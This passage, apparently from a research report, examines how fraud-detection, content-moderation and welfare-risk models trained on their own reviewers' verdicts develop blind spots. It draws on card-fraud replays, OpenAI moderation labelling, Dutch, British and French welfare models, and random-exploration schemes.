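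Professional investigators may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and four without it. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects than the other six. Experience doesn't fully prevent the bias, since *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found the lower evidence threshold among people with domain expertise too. But the jump from 40% to over 80% in the crowdwork experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an experienced fraud team.

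Following the model can also correct a human error. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and they accepted or incorporated its answer in about half of the cases. Some of those changes might be deference, since the annotators could see its answer, but they did not defer automatically, because they didn't adopt it in the other half.

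In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's. Their routine labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine categories, but recall was often only about 0.5, and the model found examples they had overlooked. A fraud team that stored both the first and revised verdicts could benefit from such corrections and still test its model on verdicts the score had not influenced.

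### Hints for video moderators

In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) deliberately built this loop at Google. Moderators have limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed policies to remember. The researchers trained models on moderators' past labels to predict where a video broke a policy, then displayed the predictions as "hints". The first version graphed the scores along the video's timeline. The second marked suspect segments, which moderators could accept or reject.

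Two ordinary moderators and a more experienced quality reviewer judged each test video, and the researchers treated the quality reviewer's decision as correct. On a sample of normal traffic, the graphs raised the ordinary moderators' precision by about 10% and their recall by 1%, compared with working without hints. Adding the marked segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by 6%, though this version also covered 18 policies instead of 7. The graphs cut review time by 14% on policy-breaking videos longer than ten minutes.

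Over three months, moderators supplied about 12–13% more examples of violations in three policy areas, and a measure of the models' precision across levels of recall rose by 5–9%. The researchers tested the models on labels that moderators produced without the marked segments, which avoids much of the inflation that Schroeder and colleagues found. They did not report a parallel model trained on labels produced without the marked segments, so the gain may come simply from more data.

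Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign that moderators relied too much on the hints. Moderators accepted 35% of them, close to the 40% minimum precision the system was tuned for, and 56% of the violations they marked did not overlap with any hint. The second figure is stronger evidence than the first, because it shows that moderators kept looking elsewhere in the video. If 40 of 100 hints are right, moderators who accept 35 at random will have the same acceptance rate, but about 21 of the hints they accept will be wrong. The gains in decision quality make random acceptance unlikely, but they depend on the verdicts of experienced reviewers, who may have seen the hints too, since Deodhar and colleagues describe them as looking beyond the hints.

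### Language models as reviewers

An organisation could try to avoid human suggestibility by having a language model write the verdicts. Some evidence supports this. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven models with human advisers who faced investors keen to buy. The humans suppressed 16–26% of warnings about high-risk investments, while the models suppressed almost none. The models also endorsed low-risk investments only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the humans. With the same tendency in a review queue, they might wrongly confirm more false alarms. However, advising an investor is a different task from judging a flagged case.

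*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent on 60 flagged and unflagged cases, with access to a fraud classifier's score and other evidence. The agent was right about 39 of them. Calling every case with a score above 0.5 fraudulent gave 43 correct answers. The difference of four cases could be chance, but the agent added little to the classifier's score, and about a third of its verdicts would have been wrong as training labels. A rule that sent cases to a person when the agent was unsure or contradicted a confident classifier caught only 2 of the agent's 21 errors.

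Language models' answers can also shift towards a number they are shown. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were affected at least as much as people, with reasoning models affected least. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues collected 41,500 responses from Jev, a model designed for fast, structured decisions. Jev avoided many typical human biases, but irrelevant numbers and the order of the options affected its judgements. Some manipulations changed its stated probabilities even when its answers stayed the same, so a team that trains on those probabilities could import a bias that the verdicts don't show. Neither study used a fraud score, which is relevant evidence and might reasonably influence a reviewer.

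Using one model to check another is not an independent test either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama and GPT-4, which come from different developers, agreed with each other more than with people. Llama's F1 score was .62 against GPT-4's labels and .44 against unaided human labels.

*Auto-Features* (2026) labelled features in car adverts and used a language model to assess its human annotators. Its original exclusion rule, which also considered agreement with other people, excluded nobody. The researchers then removed two annotators who agreed poorly with the model and replaced their 30 records, out of 5,440, with the model's own labels. Chance-corrected agreement between humans and the model rose slightly, from .687 to .693. A manual check confirmed that the two annotators had misunderstood the task, and replacing so few records makes little difference. But an organisation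 that routinely replaced disagreeing reviewers' verdicts this way would raise its model's measured accuracy whether or not the model was right.

### When experts agree

If nobody can check verdicts against outcomes, agreement among experts may be the best available evidence that the verdicts are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) develops the earlier proposal to trust experts where they agree, using data from 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County child welfare hotline.

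As before, the researchers infer that workers agree when a model predicts their decision with at least 95% probability. But only one worker decides on each call, and workers on different shifts receive different calls, so a confident prediction might reflect one person's habits. The researchers therefore estimate how much the prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They accept that the workers agree if no worker has much influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over several workers who mostly shift it in the same direction. For those calls, the workers' decision becomes the training label even if an outcome is on record.

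This can also narrow the gap between the label and the target. The county's model predicts whether authorities will remove a child from home, but workers want to know whether the child is at risk, and a family may need help even if the child isn't removed. A model trained on removals did poorly at prioritising calls that led to services for the family or to a finding that the allegations were true. A model trained on workers' decisions did better on both and worse on removals. A model trained on the combined labels also did better on services and findings than the removal model, and about as well on removals. All three outcomes exist only for investigated calls, so the comparison can't show whether workers were right about the calls they screened out.

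The researchers used simulated emergency-room decisions to test what happens when experts are wrong. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but some patients who needed priority were never admitted. The table gives the AUC for identifying all patients who needed priority, including those not admitted.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Expert decisions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
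| Accurate on most patients, random on the rest | .796 | .544 | .858 |
| Half of them screen out every woman | .795 | .669 | .816 |
| All screen out 80% of women who need priority | .795 | .612 | .807 |
| All screen out every woman | .795 | .544 | .602 |

The method withstands a strong bias as long as the bias doesn't make the experts' decisions almost certain. When experts wrongly screen out 80% of women who need priority, their decisions usually fall short of the 95% cut-off, so the method relies on outcomes instead. When every expert screens out every woman, the method treats the bias as expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the combined labels sharply change the selection rates of different groups. The change was much larger in the last simulation than in the others, but such a change can also be a legitimate correction, so it is only a reason to suspect bias.

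A model's suggestions may not remove a shared bias. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people judged online disputes between parties of unequal power. Those who saw suggestions described as AI-generated still showed biases related to that inequality.

The hotline data also have the advantage of coming from 2010 to 2014, before the county gave workers a risk score, so a score could not have caused the workers to agree. A fraud team may not have such data. Once every reviewer sees the same score, they may agree because of it, as the annotators did when GPT-4's suggestions were highlighted, and the method would then treat the model's errors as expert consensus.

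### Cases that nobody tested

A missing verdict can also enter the data as a negative one, for example when medical records count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term *disparate censorship* for differences in testing rates between groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 sick people, and doctors test 80 of the sick in one group but only 40 in the other. The records then show illness rates of 8% and 4%.

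Chang and Wiens later proposed a correction that replaces the false negatives with estimates, called pseudo-labels:

1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model on everyone to predict each patient's chance of being tested.
3. Keep the real results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the first model's estimated probability of illness as a label.
4. Retrain the first model on all patients, with a penalty that lowers the estimates for untested patients whom doctors would normally have tested.
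5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty uses the recorded negative as weak evidence. If an untested patient has an estimated risk of 30%, and doctors almost always test such patients, the loss in step 4 is lowest when the estimate falls to about 23%. If doctors never test such patients, the estimate stays at 30%. The penalty therefore lowers estimates less for patients from an undertested group, which counteracts the bias in the records.

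In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of all patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. The median AUC was .787 with pseudo-labels, compared with .657 when untested patients counted as healthy. Training on tested patients alone did slightly better, at .815, but was less dependable, with a worst AUC of .623 across different patterns of illness, compared with .768 for pseudo-labels. The researchers also tried pseudo-labels on hospital records of 5,301 patients, hiding some sepsis diagnoses according to simulated testing decisions. The median AUC was .620, close to the .633 of a model trained on every diagnosis.

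The method helps less when the flagging model uses a fixed threshold. Claims below the threshold have no chance of review, so the penalty doesn't affect them and their pseudo-labels are extrapolated from flagged claims. The insurer's B frauds would keep their low scores. The method also treats test results as correct. If investigators wrongly confirmed claims from movers, the method would spread that error to movers whose claims nobody reviewed.

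Reviewers can also leave parts of a case unlabeled. At Google, the lack of a recorded violation in a video segment was only weak evidence that the segment was safe, because the moderator might not have watched it. Deodhar and colleagues got more reliable negative labels from the button for rejecting hints, because a moderator who pressed it had considered the hint.

### Knowledge missing from the data

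One argument for training on verdicts is that reviewers often know more than the model. A hotline worker hears the caller, and an investigator can phone a claimant or visit a repair shop. Their verdicts can be better labels than anything the firm could compute from its records, and sometimes better than a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that replacing outcomes with expert decisions brings the labels closer to the target, on average, if the decisions match the target more often than the outcomes do in the cases where they are substituted. The hotline results suggest that the decisions met this condition for some kinds of risk to children, but the data alone cannot establish that.

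The argument is much weaker when reviewers spend two minutes looking at the same fields as the model, with its score at the top of the page. They may still interpret those fields better than the model does, but their verdicts add no new facts. To test whether the verdicts are independent, the insurer could send 50 of its confirmed frauds to investigators who can't see the score or the first verdict. For the month with a measured precision of 52%, investigators who make no mistakes should find about 12 of the 50 to be honest.

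A model can learn only part of the extra information a reviewer has. If a worker's decision depends on a caller's tone of voice, the recorded facts won't predict that decision with 95% certainty, so the expert-agreement method will leave the call out. The method passes on experts' shared judgement about recorded facts. An investigator's phone call makes the label for that claim more accurate, but the next model must score similar claims without one.

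The same knowledge that improves verdicts also leaves labels missing not at random if investigators use it to choose which claims to open.

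## Payment fraud, content moderation and welfare checks in practice

In a working system, selection, reviewer error and retraining happen at once, and nobody knows the true outcome of every case. To show that retraining had created a blind spot, an organisation would need the labels used to train several successive models and the outcomes of cases that none of those models selected. Few organisations publish both, but some describe where their labels come from, which gives an idea of how easily a blind spot could persist.

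### One hundred cards a day

Card fraud has unusually good labels from outside the review process, because cardholders read their statements and dispute charges they don't recognise. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The payment terminal and hand-written rules deny some requests outright. More rules and a model score the purchases that go through. Investigators then call the cardholders behind the most suspicious purchases and block the card if they find fraud.

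The purchases that went through get their labels in three ways:

- Investigators' verdicts arrive quickly but cover very few cards. The study assumes 100 cards a day, when its larger dataset averaged about 185,000 purchases a day.
- Cardholders' disputes arrive later, depending on how often people check their statements and how long the paperwork takes.
- Every other purchase counts as genuine once enough time has passed without a dispute.

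Investigators also check the other recent purchases on each flagged card. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card once in a familiar way and once in a way the model has never learned to recognise. The model flags the first purchase, and the investigator who follows it up labels the second one too. A card company can therefore discover by accident a type of fraud that its model misses. The insurer in the worked example could not discover its B frauds this way, because nothing connected them to the claims it reviewed.

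The researchers replayed two sets of online purchases by European cardholders, 21.8 million from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. About 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day, a model ranked the new purchases and sent 100 cards to the simulated investigators, and the researchers then retrained it. Each model that learned from the investigators' verdicts received verdicts only on the cards it had selected. The remaining labels arrived a week late. The table gives results for the larger dataset.

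| Labels used for training | Alerted purchases that were fraudulent | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC over all purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 73% | 32% | .87 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | .94 |
| Both kinds in one training set | 61% | 25% | .91 |
| A separate model for each kind, scores averaged | 77% | 37% | .94 |
| Every purchase in the past week, labelled at once | 63% | 30% | .96 |

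Combining both kinds of label in one training set hardly helped, because the late labels vastly outnumbered the investigators' verdicts. With two separate models, investigators would have found 37 fraudulent cards a day instead of 25. On the smaller dataset, they would have found 35 instead of 22.

The model trained only on investigators' verdicts comes closest to a closed retraining loop. Its alerts were better than those of the model in the last row, which had a label for every purchase in the past week but covered a shorter period. Yet it was the worst of the five at ranking purchases overall, placing a random genuine purchase above a random fraudulent one about 13% of the time, compared with 4% for the fully labelled model. A company that compared these two models only on the quality of their alerts would have chosen the one that ranked purchases less accurately overall.

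This is good evidence of how selective labels affect a model, but it comes from a replay, and the study did not track a particular blind spot from one model to the next. In the live system, late labels from cardholders would also have corrected some of the errors.

The study also tested inverse-probability weighting on the investigators' verdicts. In the larger dataset, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the purchases most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so weighting reduces the influence of the examples that investigators need the model to learn from. Part of the drop may instead be due to the weighted model using a different kind of random forest. The same weighting did improve a model when the researchers drew the labelled purchases at random from those above €500.

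A company could instead ask investigators to check some purchases because the answers would be informative. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because investigators are there to stop fraud and would ignore requests to check purchases that were probably genuine.

### Fraud that nobody reports

Counting undisputed purchases as genuine mislabels some fraud, just as counting unchecked claims as honest does. Suppose thieves use stolen cards to make 100 large purchases and set up 100 small monthly subscriptions, and cardholders notice 90 of the purchases but only 30 of the subscriptions. The records then show 70 fraudulent subscriptions as genuine but only 10 fraudulent large purchases, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of subscriptions more than that of large purchases.

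The same labels also distort the evaluation. If a model flagged one of the 70 unreported subscriptions in a replay, the researchers would count the flag as a false alarm. In the live system, an investigator would call the cardholder and probably confirm the fraud. Replays can therefore underrate a model that is good at finding fraud that cardholders overlook.

Some labels come from neither alerts nor cardholders. According to Tax and colleagues, fraud investigators at online shops also follow up customer service complaints and look for new fraud trends on their own initiative. When they find an attack that the model doesn't recognise, they can write a rule to catch it until the model has learned to. These investigations give the model examples it would never have selected, but only if somebody notices the attack. Tax and colleagues also say that researchers know little about how fraudsters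 respond to detection.

For these reasons, Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen (2023), in *Look and You Will Find It*, consider it unlikely that a fraud team would learn from its alerts alone, and they simulate that case only as an extreme baseline. A feedback loop with no other source of labels is therefore mostly a theoretical worst case in payment fraud. It is more realistic for frauds where no victim checks a statement, such as false insurance claims.

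### Rare categories in content moderation

Harmful text can be much rarer than card fraud. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early moderation classifier at OpenAI. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful content with threats. To find 100 hateful and threatening prompts by random selection, OpenAI would have needed to label about 590,000 prompts. It also had few outside labels, since someone who types a threat into a language model is unlikely to report it.

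OpenAI's solution was to use the current model to help select what to label. The model scores a large random sample of live traffic, and labellers then get prompts from three streams: prompts chosen at random, prompts that score above a threshold, and prompts that score close to 0.5, where the model is least certain.

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. In both cases, they started with 6,000 public examples and trained models over three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 new prompts and labelled about 2,000 of them.

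| Category | Share of randomly chosen prompts | Share of prompts from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| No violation | 96.57% | 59.54% |

At these rates, three rounds of random selection would yield about two hateful threats, and the mixture about 40. The mixture also improved results more in every category, with up to a tenfold gain for rare ones. Here, a model that chose its own training cases improved over successive rounds. But the experiment did not include a model that learned only from cases it scored highly, as the insurer's does, so we don't know how much the other two streams contributed.

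Prompts that the model confidently scores as harmless can reach labellers only through the random stream. That stream gives every prompt it draws from some chance of a label, so the overlap condition holds, but the chance may be too small to help much. If a third of each round's 2,000 prompts were random, a hateful threat of any kind would turn up in that stream about once every five rounds. A type of threat that the model had failed to learn would turn up even less often. OpenAI might wait years for enough random examples to correct such an error, unless it labelled far more prompts.

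Rarity also makes misses hard to measure. The team evaluated its models on about 5,500 prompts from live traffic. A random sample of that size would include about five cases of self-harm and one or two hateful threats, far too few to estimate recall. If the team had used a model to find more cases, the estimate would mostly cover the sorts of content a model can find.

The audits of labellers had a similar limitation. In each category, auditors examined ten prompts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored as more likely than not to be harmful. The second group was meant to reveal harmful prompts that the labellers had missed, but any that the model also missed did not affect the result.

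OpenAI had two other sources of examples that did not depend on the model's scores. Before each release, staff tried to provoke mistakes (red-teaming) and found, for instance, that a "#" sign could produce a high hate score. They also used GPT-3 to generate artificial examples of rare categories. Both methods can cover a blind spot only if someone thinks to look there.

Labelled data from real traffic improved detection much more than artificial data did. For self-harm, adding 69,000 artificial examples to public data raised average precision (a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds) from .063 to .086. Adding 60,000 labelled prompts from live traffic raised it to .621. A moderation team therefore can't easily avoid the selection problem by training on other data.

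### Dutch cities and their past investigations

Welfare agencies also have few outside labels. Claimants may not realise they were overpaid, and those who lied have no reason to report it. Agencies can compare their records with those of other public bodies and employers, but they depend on their own investigations to find many kinds of error.

Rotterdam used a model to score residents' risk of welfare fraud. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) recount how journalists obtained the model and tested it with anonymised data on residents. Non-Dutch mothers who were short of money had some of the highest scores, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised those scores further. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

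The Rotterdam tests show which residents the model treated as risky, but not whether those residents had more errors in their claims or whether the city's earlier choices about whom to investigate had raised their scores. A retraining loop could produce this pattern, but so could a single round of training on biased data.

Amsterdam was more open about its model, Smart Check, which was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city stated in the Dutch register of public algorithms that it had trained the model on historical data, that the model used 15 data points, and that an employee would check the applications the model flagged. Lighthouse Reports adds that the historical data were past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The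 city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

This difference affects what the threshold means. Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of real applications are. Suppose also that cases worth investigating look the same in both groups, as do the rest. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by (7/93)/(50/50), or 0.075, converts this to odds of 0.096 to 1 for real applications, a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with more than a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 7% is the share that staff flagged and not a measured error rate. But it suggests why a model trained on selected cases could flag far too many people.

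The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the difference between people with Western and non-Western nationalities.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It mostly led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem changed little. The city shelved the project that November.

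Lighthouse Reports thinks a threshold that was too low explains part of the poor performance, but has no clear explanation for the reversed bias. Amsterdam stopped before it had retrained the model on cases the model had selected, so the pilot is not an example of a retraining loop. It is evidence of an earlier step, in which a model learned from cases that caseworkers had selected and then performed badly on everyone else.

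Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. A city can calculate this from investigations of flagged people and a count of applicants in each group, so selective labels don't prevent it. Comparing how many problem applications the model misses in each group would also require investigating people it didn't flag.

### Random checks alongside a British model

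The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does investigate some of those people. It uses a model to assess requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024–25 it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Staff review the requests that the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, explains that staff also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, partly so that the department can monitor what the model misses. Staff aren't shown risk scores or told whether the model referred a request, which limits how much the scores influence their decisions. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would refuse to do random checks of low-risk cases like these.

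DWP combines the low-risk sample with a random sample of high-risk requests. It reports that fraud was 2.9 times as common among requests the model flagged as in the combined sample. The annex describes the two parts as combined "in equal proportions", which probably means that the department drew the same fraction of each group, so that the sample represents all requests. It can't mean that each group made up half of the sample, because the ratio then could not exceed 2, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud.

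If so, we can work out the model's recall from the share of requests it flags:

Recall = (fraud rate among flagged requests ÷ fraud rate among all requests) × share flagged = 2.9 × share flagged

A model that flagged 5% of requests would catch about 15% of the fraud, and one that flagged 20% would catch 58%. DWP can do this calculation, but outsiders can't, because the department has withheld the scale of the model's use. Its official estimate of total fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 is too wide to help, ranging from £0 to £60 million.

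The fairness assessment compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. Multiplying the two gives the relative rate of detected fraud.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Correct referrals | Detected fraud per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
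| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, although a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple. DWP regards this result as good because both of its measures are below 1, which is a generous reading. However, the department found the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals inconsistent, and decided to retrain the model.

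Selective labels matter most in the last column. Detected fraud was only a fifth as common among people who reported an illness as among those who did not. People who reported an illness may commit less fraud, or the model may miss more of it because it seldom refers them. The random sample of low-risk requests could help distinguish these explanations, but the assessment doesn't break it down by group. The assessment's correct-referral figures come entirely from cases the model selected, although it doesn't use the term "selective labels".

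Whether DWP has a retraining loop depends on the model's training data. According to the department's transparency record, published in December 2025, the target comes from "historic Advances outcome data", and DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. DWP withholds details of the training data. If those data include the randomly chosen low-risk requests, suitably weighted, new models can learn from the fraud that earlier ones missed. If they contain only referred requests, the random sample would still show that the model was missing fraud, but retraining would not correct this.

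### A French model built on random checks

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, has published more about its training data. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month and use a risk model to select some of them for checks. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a new version, which the offices began using in January 2026.

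Every year, the agency checks 6,000 randomly selected households. It built the new model from two years of these checks, or 12,000 cases, so an earlier model's risk scores did not determine which cases were in the data. The new model predicts whether a household was overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. This was true of 18% of the sample, or about 2,160 positive examples. France's national audit office examines whether the sample is representative.

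Cnaf also keeps the model unchanged for several years, which it says rules out feedback loops. That is correct for loops through the training data. The previous model led to 166,000 checks in 2024, many times more than the random survey provides, but under the new policy the results of such checks don't enter the model.

Under this policy, a model becomes outdated. The previous version relied on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and remained in use until the end of 2025, despite major changes to benefit rules in 2019 and 2021. The new version already has a similar problem, because its random checks cover a period before the agency started filling in claimants' income for them. That change should prevent many errors, so Cnaf had to build a second version that allows for it.

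Random checks also let the agency estimate what it misses. Extrapolating from the survey, Cnaf reports that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. These figures cover all of its checks, not just those the model selects.

Random sampling protects the agency from gaps in its data created by selection, and the sample is large enough to measure common errors, but it contains too few rare errors for a model to learn much about who makes them. An error that affects one household in 1,000 would appear about 12 times among the 12,000 cases, even though nearly 14,000 of the 13.8 million households would have it.

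Random data have not settled the dispute over discrimination either. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, is challenging the model in court with other organisations. In a February 2026 filing, it points out that an internal study by the agency covered both the old and the new model (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The coalition says in its press release that this study acknowledged discriminatory effects.

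In Cnaf's model, a household's risk score goes up if it receives the minimum income benefit or the in-work benefit. Random checks may accurately show that these households have more overpayments, perhaps because their benefits depend on frequent income declarations. Inspectors who rely on a model that learns this will still check poorer households more often. According to the November 2025 minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, the agency will find it hard to avoid a debate about selecting people for checks at random instead.

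### Why an undiscovered blind spot leaves no record

Case records are much better at exposing false alarms than missed cases, because a person who comes under suspicion can complain, while nobody complains about a false claim that an agency paid without question. IMA (2026), a report by a British watchdog for citizens' rights, followed stakeholders' concerns about how DWP's use of machine learning affected certain nationalities. Weerts and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud after using citizenship as a risk factor. Officials put citizenship into the model deliberately, so the harm did not depend on a feedback loop, although the scandal is sometimes cited as a warning about them.

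Published cases of blind spots are also selectively labelled, because they include only those that organisations discovered and published. For example, 100 organisations might retrain flagging models on their own verdicts, and 40 of them might have a serious blind spot. If ten of the 40 discovered it through outside labels or random checks, and three of those published what they found, there would be three case reports. There would also be three if only three of the 100 organisations had a blind spot and all three discovered it and published. We therefore can't tell from the number of reports whether the problem affects 3% of organisations or 40%.

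A lack of reports is informative only if organisations have checked cases their models did not select, and how informative it is depends on how many they checked. If the insurer in the worked example reviewed 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims and found no fraud, it could be about 95% confident that the fraud rate among unflagged claims was below 1%. But it leaves 9,800 claims unflagged every month, so it could still be missing almost 100 frauds a month, more than the 80 it catches.

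## Evidence on random investigation

The insurer in the worked example could restore overlap by choosing some of its reviews by lottery, so that every claim has a chance of selection. A lottery also stops investigators' unrecorded hunches from affecting which claims they open, so the labels are missing at random by design. Liu and colleagues get exact answers if labels are missing at random and every case has at least a fixed minimum chance of selection, but only ranges if decision-makers act on unrecorded information. Investigators must review every claim drawn, because if they skip those that look dull, selection again depends on their judgement.

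### Three ways to explore

Suppose the insurer still reviews 200 claims a month but lets the model choose only 150 of them and uses the other 50 to explore. The model leaves 9,850 claims unflagged. It estimates a 10% chance of fraud for 400 of these and a 0.2% chance for the other 9,450. All 100 frauds of the new kind, B, are in the larger group.

The simplest scheme gives every unflagged claim the same chance of being among the 50 drawn. A second scheme makes each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk, as in the lottery that Revelas and colleagues simulated. The third, called uncertainty sampling, selects the claims whose predicted chance of fraud is closest to 50%, because those predictions are the least certain.

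| Scheme | Chance of review at 10% predicted risk | Chance of review at 0.2% predicted risk | B frauds found in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 5 |
| Proportional to risk | 8.5% | 0.17% | about 2 |
| Where the model is unsure | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two schemes, the insurer knows every claim's chance of review and can use inverse-probability weights. A fraud found by uniform selection counts 197 times. With risk-proportional selection, a fraud from the 10% group counts about 12 times and one from the 0.2% group about 589 times. Both schemes estimate the total correctly on average, but large weights make the estimate unstable, as *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) also warns. If n frauds each have a chance p of review, the standard deviation of their weighted total is

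√(n × (1 − p) / p)

Over ten months there are 1,000 B frauds. The standard deviation is about 440 with uniform selection and 770 with risk-proportional selection. Risk-proportional selection is better at measuring fraud just below the threshold but worse for fraud the model scores as low-risk.

Uncertainty sampling misses the B frauds because the model is confidently wrong about them. It can still work well for improving a model on difficult cases. Leite (2020), in *Active Learning for Fraud Detection*, tested it in simulations on data from Feedzai clients, starting without labels. It worked well for banks and online merchants, but the study found no good results for a bank where fraud was extremely rare or for a company that processes payments for many merchants.

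Most such methods also can't start until the labelled data include both fraudulent and honest transactions. Leite added an intermediate stage that chooses transactions by comparing them with those already labelled, ignoring the labels. This improved all the schemes in the study. Looking for unfamiliar cases could suit the insurer better than looking for uncertain ones, because B frauds resemble nothing in its training data.

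With exploration, the insurer misses some of the frauds it would otherwise catch. If the fraud rate falls steadily from 60% at the top of its list of 200 claims to 20% at the bottom, the last 50 contain 12 or 13 frauds. Fifty claims selected uniformly at random to replace them would contain fewer than one on average.

### What 500 random claims would reveal

Suppose the insurer keeps its usual 200 reviews and also pays outside investigators to check a random 500 of one month's 9,800 unflagged claims. Those 9,800 include 120 fraudulent claims, 20 of the familiar kind A and all 100 of kind B. The investigators should find about six of the 120 (500 × 120/9,800).

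Six frauds in 500 claims imply about 118 among all the unflagged claims. The model caught 80, so its estimated recall is 80/198, or 40%. The exact 95% interval for the number of missed frauds runs from 45, the smallest number that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding six or more, to about 252, the largest that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding six or fewer. The corresponding interval for recall is 24% to 64%.

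That range is wide, but it excludes the 100% that the insurer would calculate from its reviewed claims, and it is much narrower than the worst-case range of 0.8% to 100%. Even 240 random reviews would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missed fraud. Repeating the sample can also reveal change. If B grew to 300 claims a month, another 500 reviews would find about 16 frauds instead of six.

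Training a model on the new kind of fraud takes far longer. About five of the six frauds would be of kind B. The insurer catches 80 A frauds a month. To collect as many B frauds, it would need about 7,800 random reviews, which would take its whole team more than three years. A small random sample therefore reveals a large blind spot long before it provides enough examples to remove it. In lending simulations, randomly approving 2–5% of refused applicants was similarly enough to expose the feedback loop.

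The insurer doesn't have to wait three years, because an investigator who reads five B claims may notice what they have in common. The team can then search for similar claims and collect examples much faster than by lottery. It should record which labels came from the search and which from the random sample, because only the random labels can be scaled up with the lottery's weights.

Some insurance claims have been investigated at random in practice. Revelas and colleagues cite Pinquet and colleagues (2007), who proposed a correction for selection bias using a dataset that included such claims. These data are valuable for the same reason as Monedo's randomly approved loans.

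### Learning from randomised decisions

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, study whether randomised decisions also lead to better decisions over time. They consider a lender whose initial threshold is too strict. If every updated model refuses everyone the previous model would have refused, the lender can never reach the best rule. Some learning methods behave this way once they make no errors on their training data, because they change only in response to errors.

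One example uses American credit scores and a bank that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends only to applicants above a cut-off score, trains a model on the results, and then uses the model to decide who gets a loan. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. With a lower initial cut-off, the decisions could be nearly optimal.

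Their remedy is an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They prove that a lender can get as close as it likes to the best possible result with such policies. For example, it could accept everyone the best rule would accept and one in n of the others. The cost of the extra loans shrinks towards zero as n grows. The lender doesn't strictly need randomness, since it could accept every nth applicant.

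One of their policies accepts everyone with a score s of at least 0 and accepts the rest with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s))

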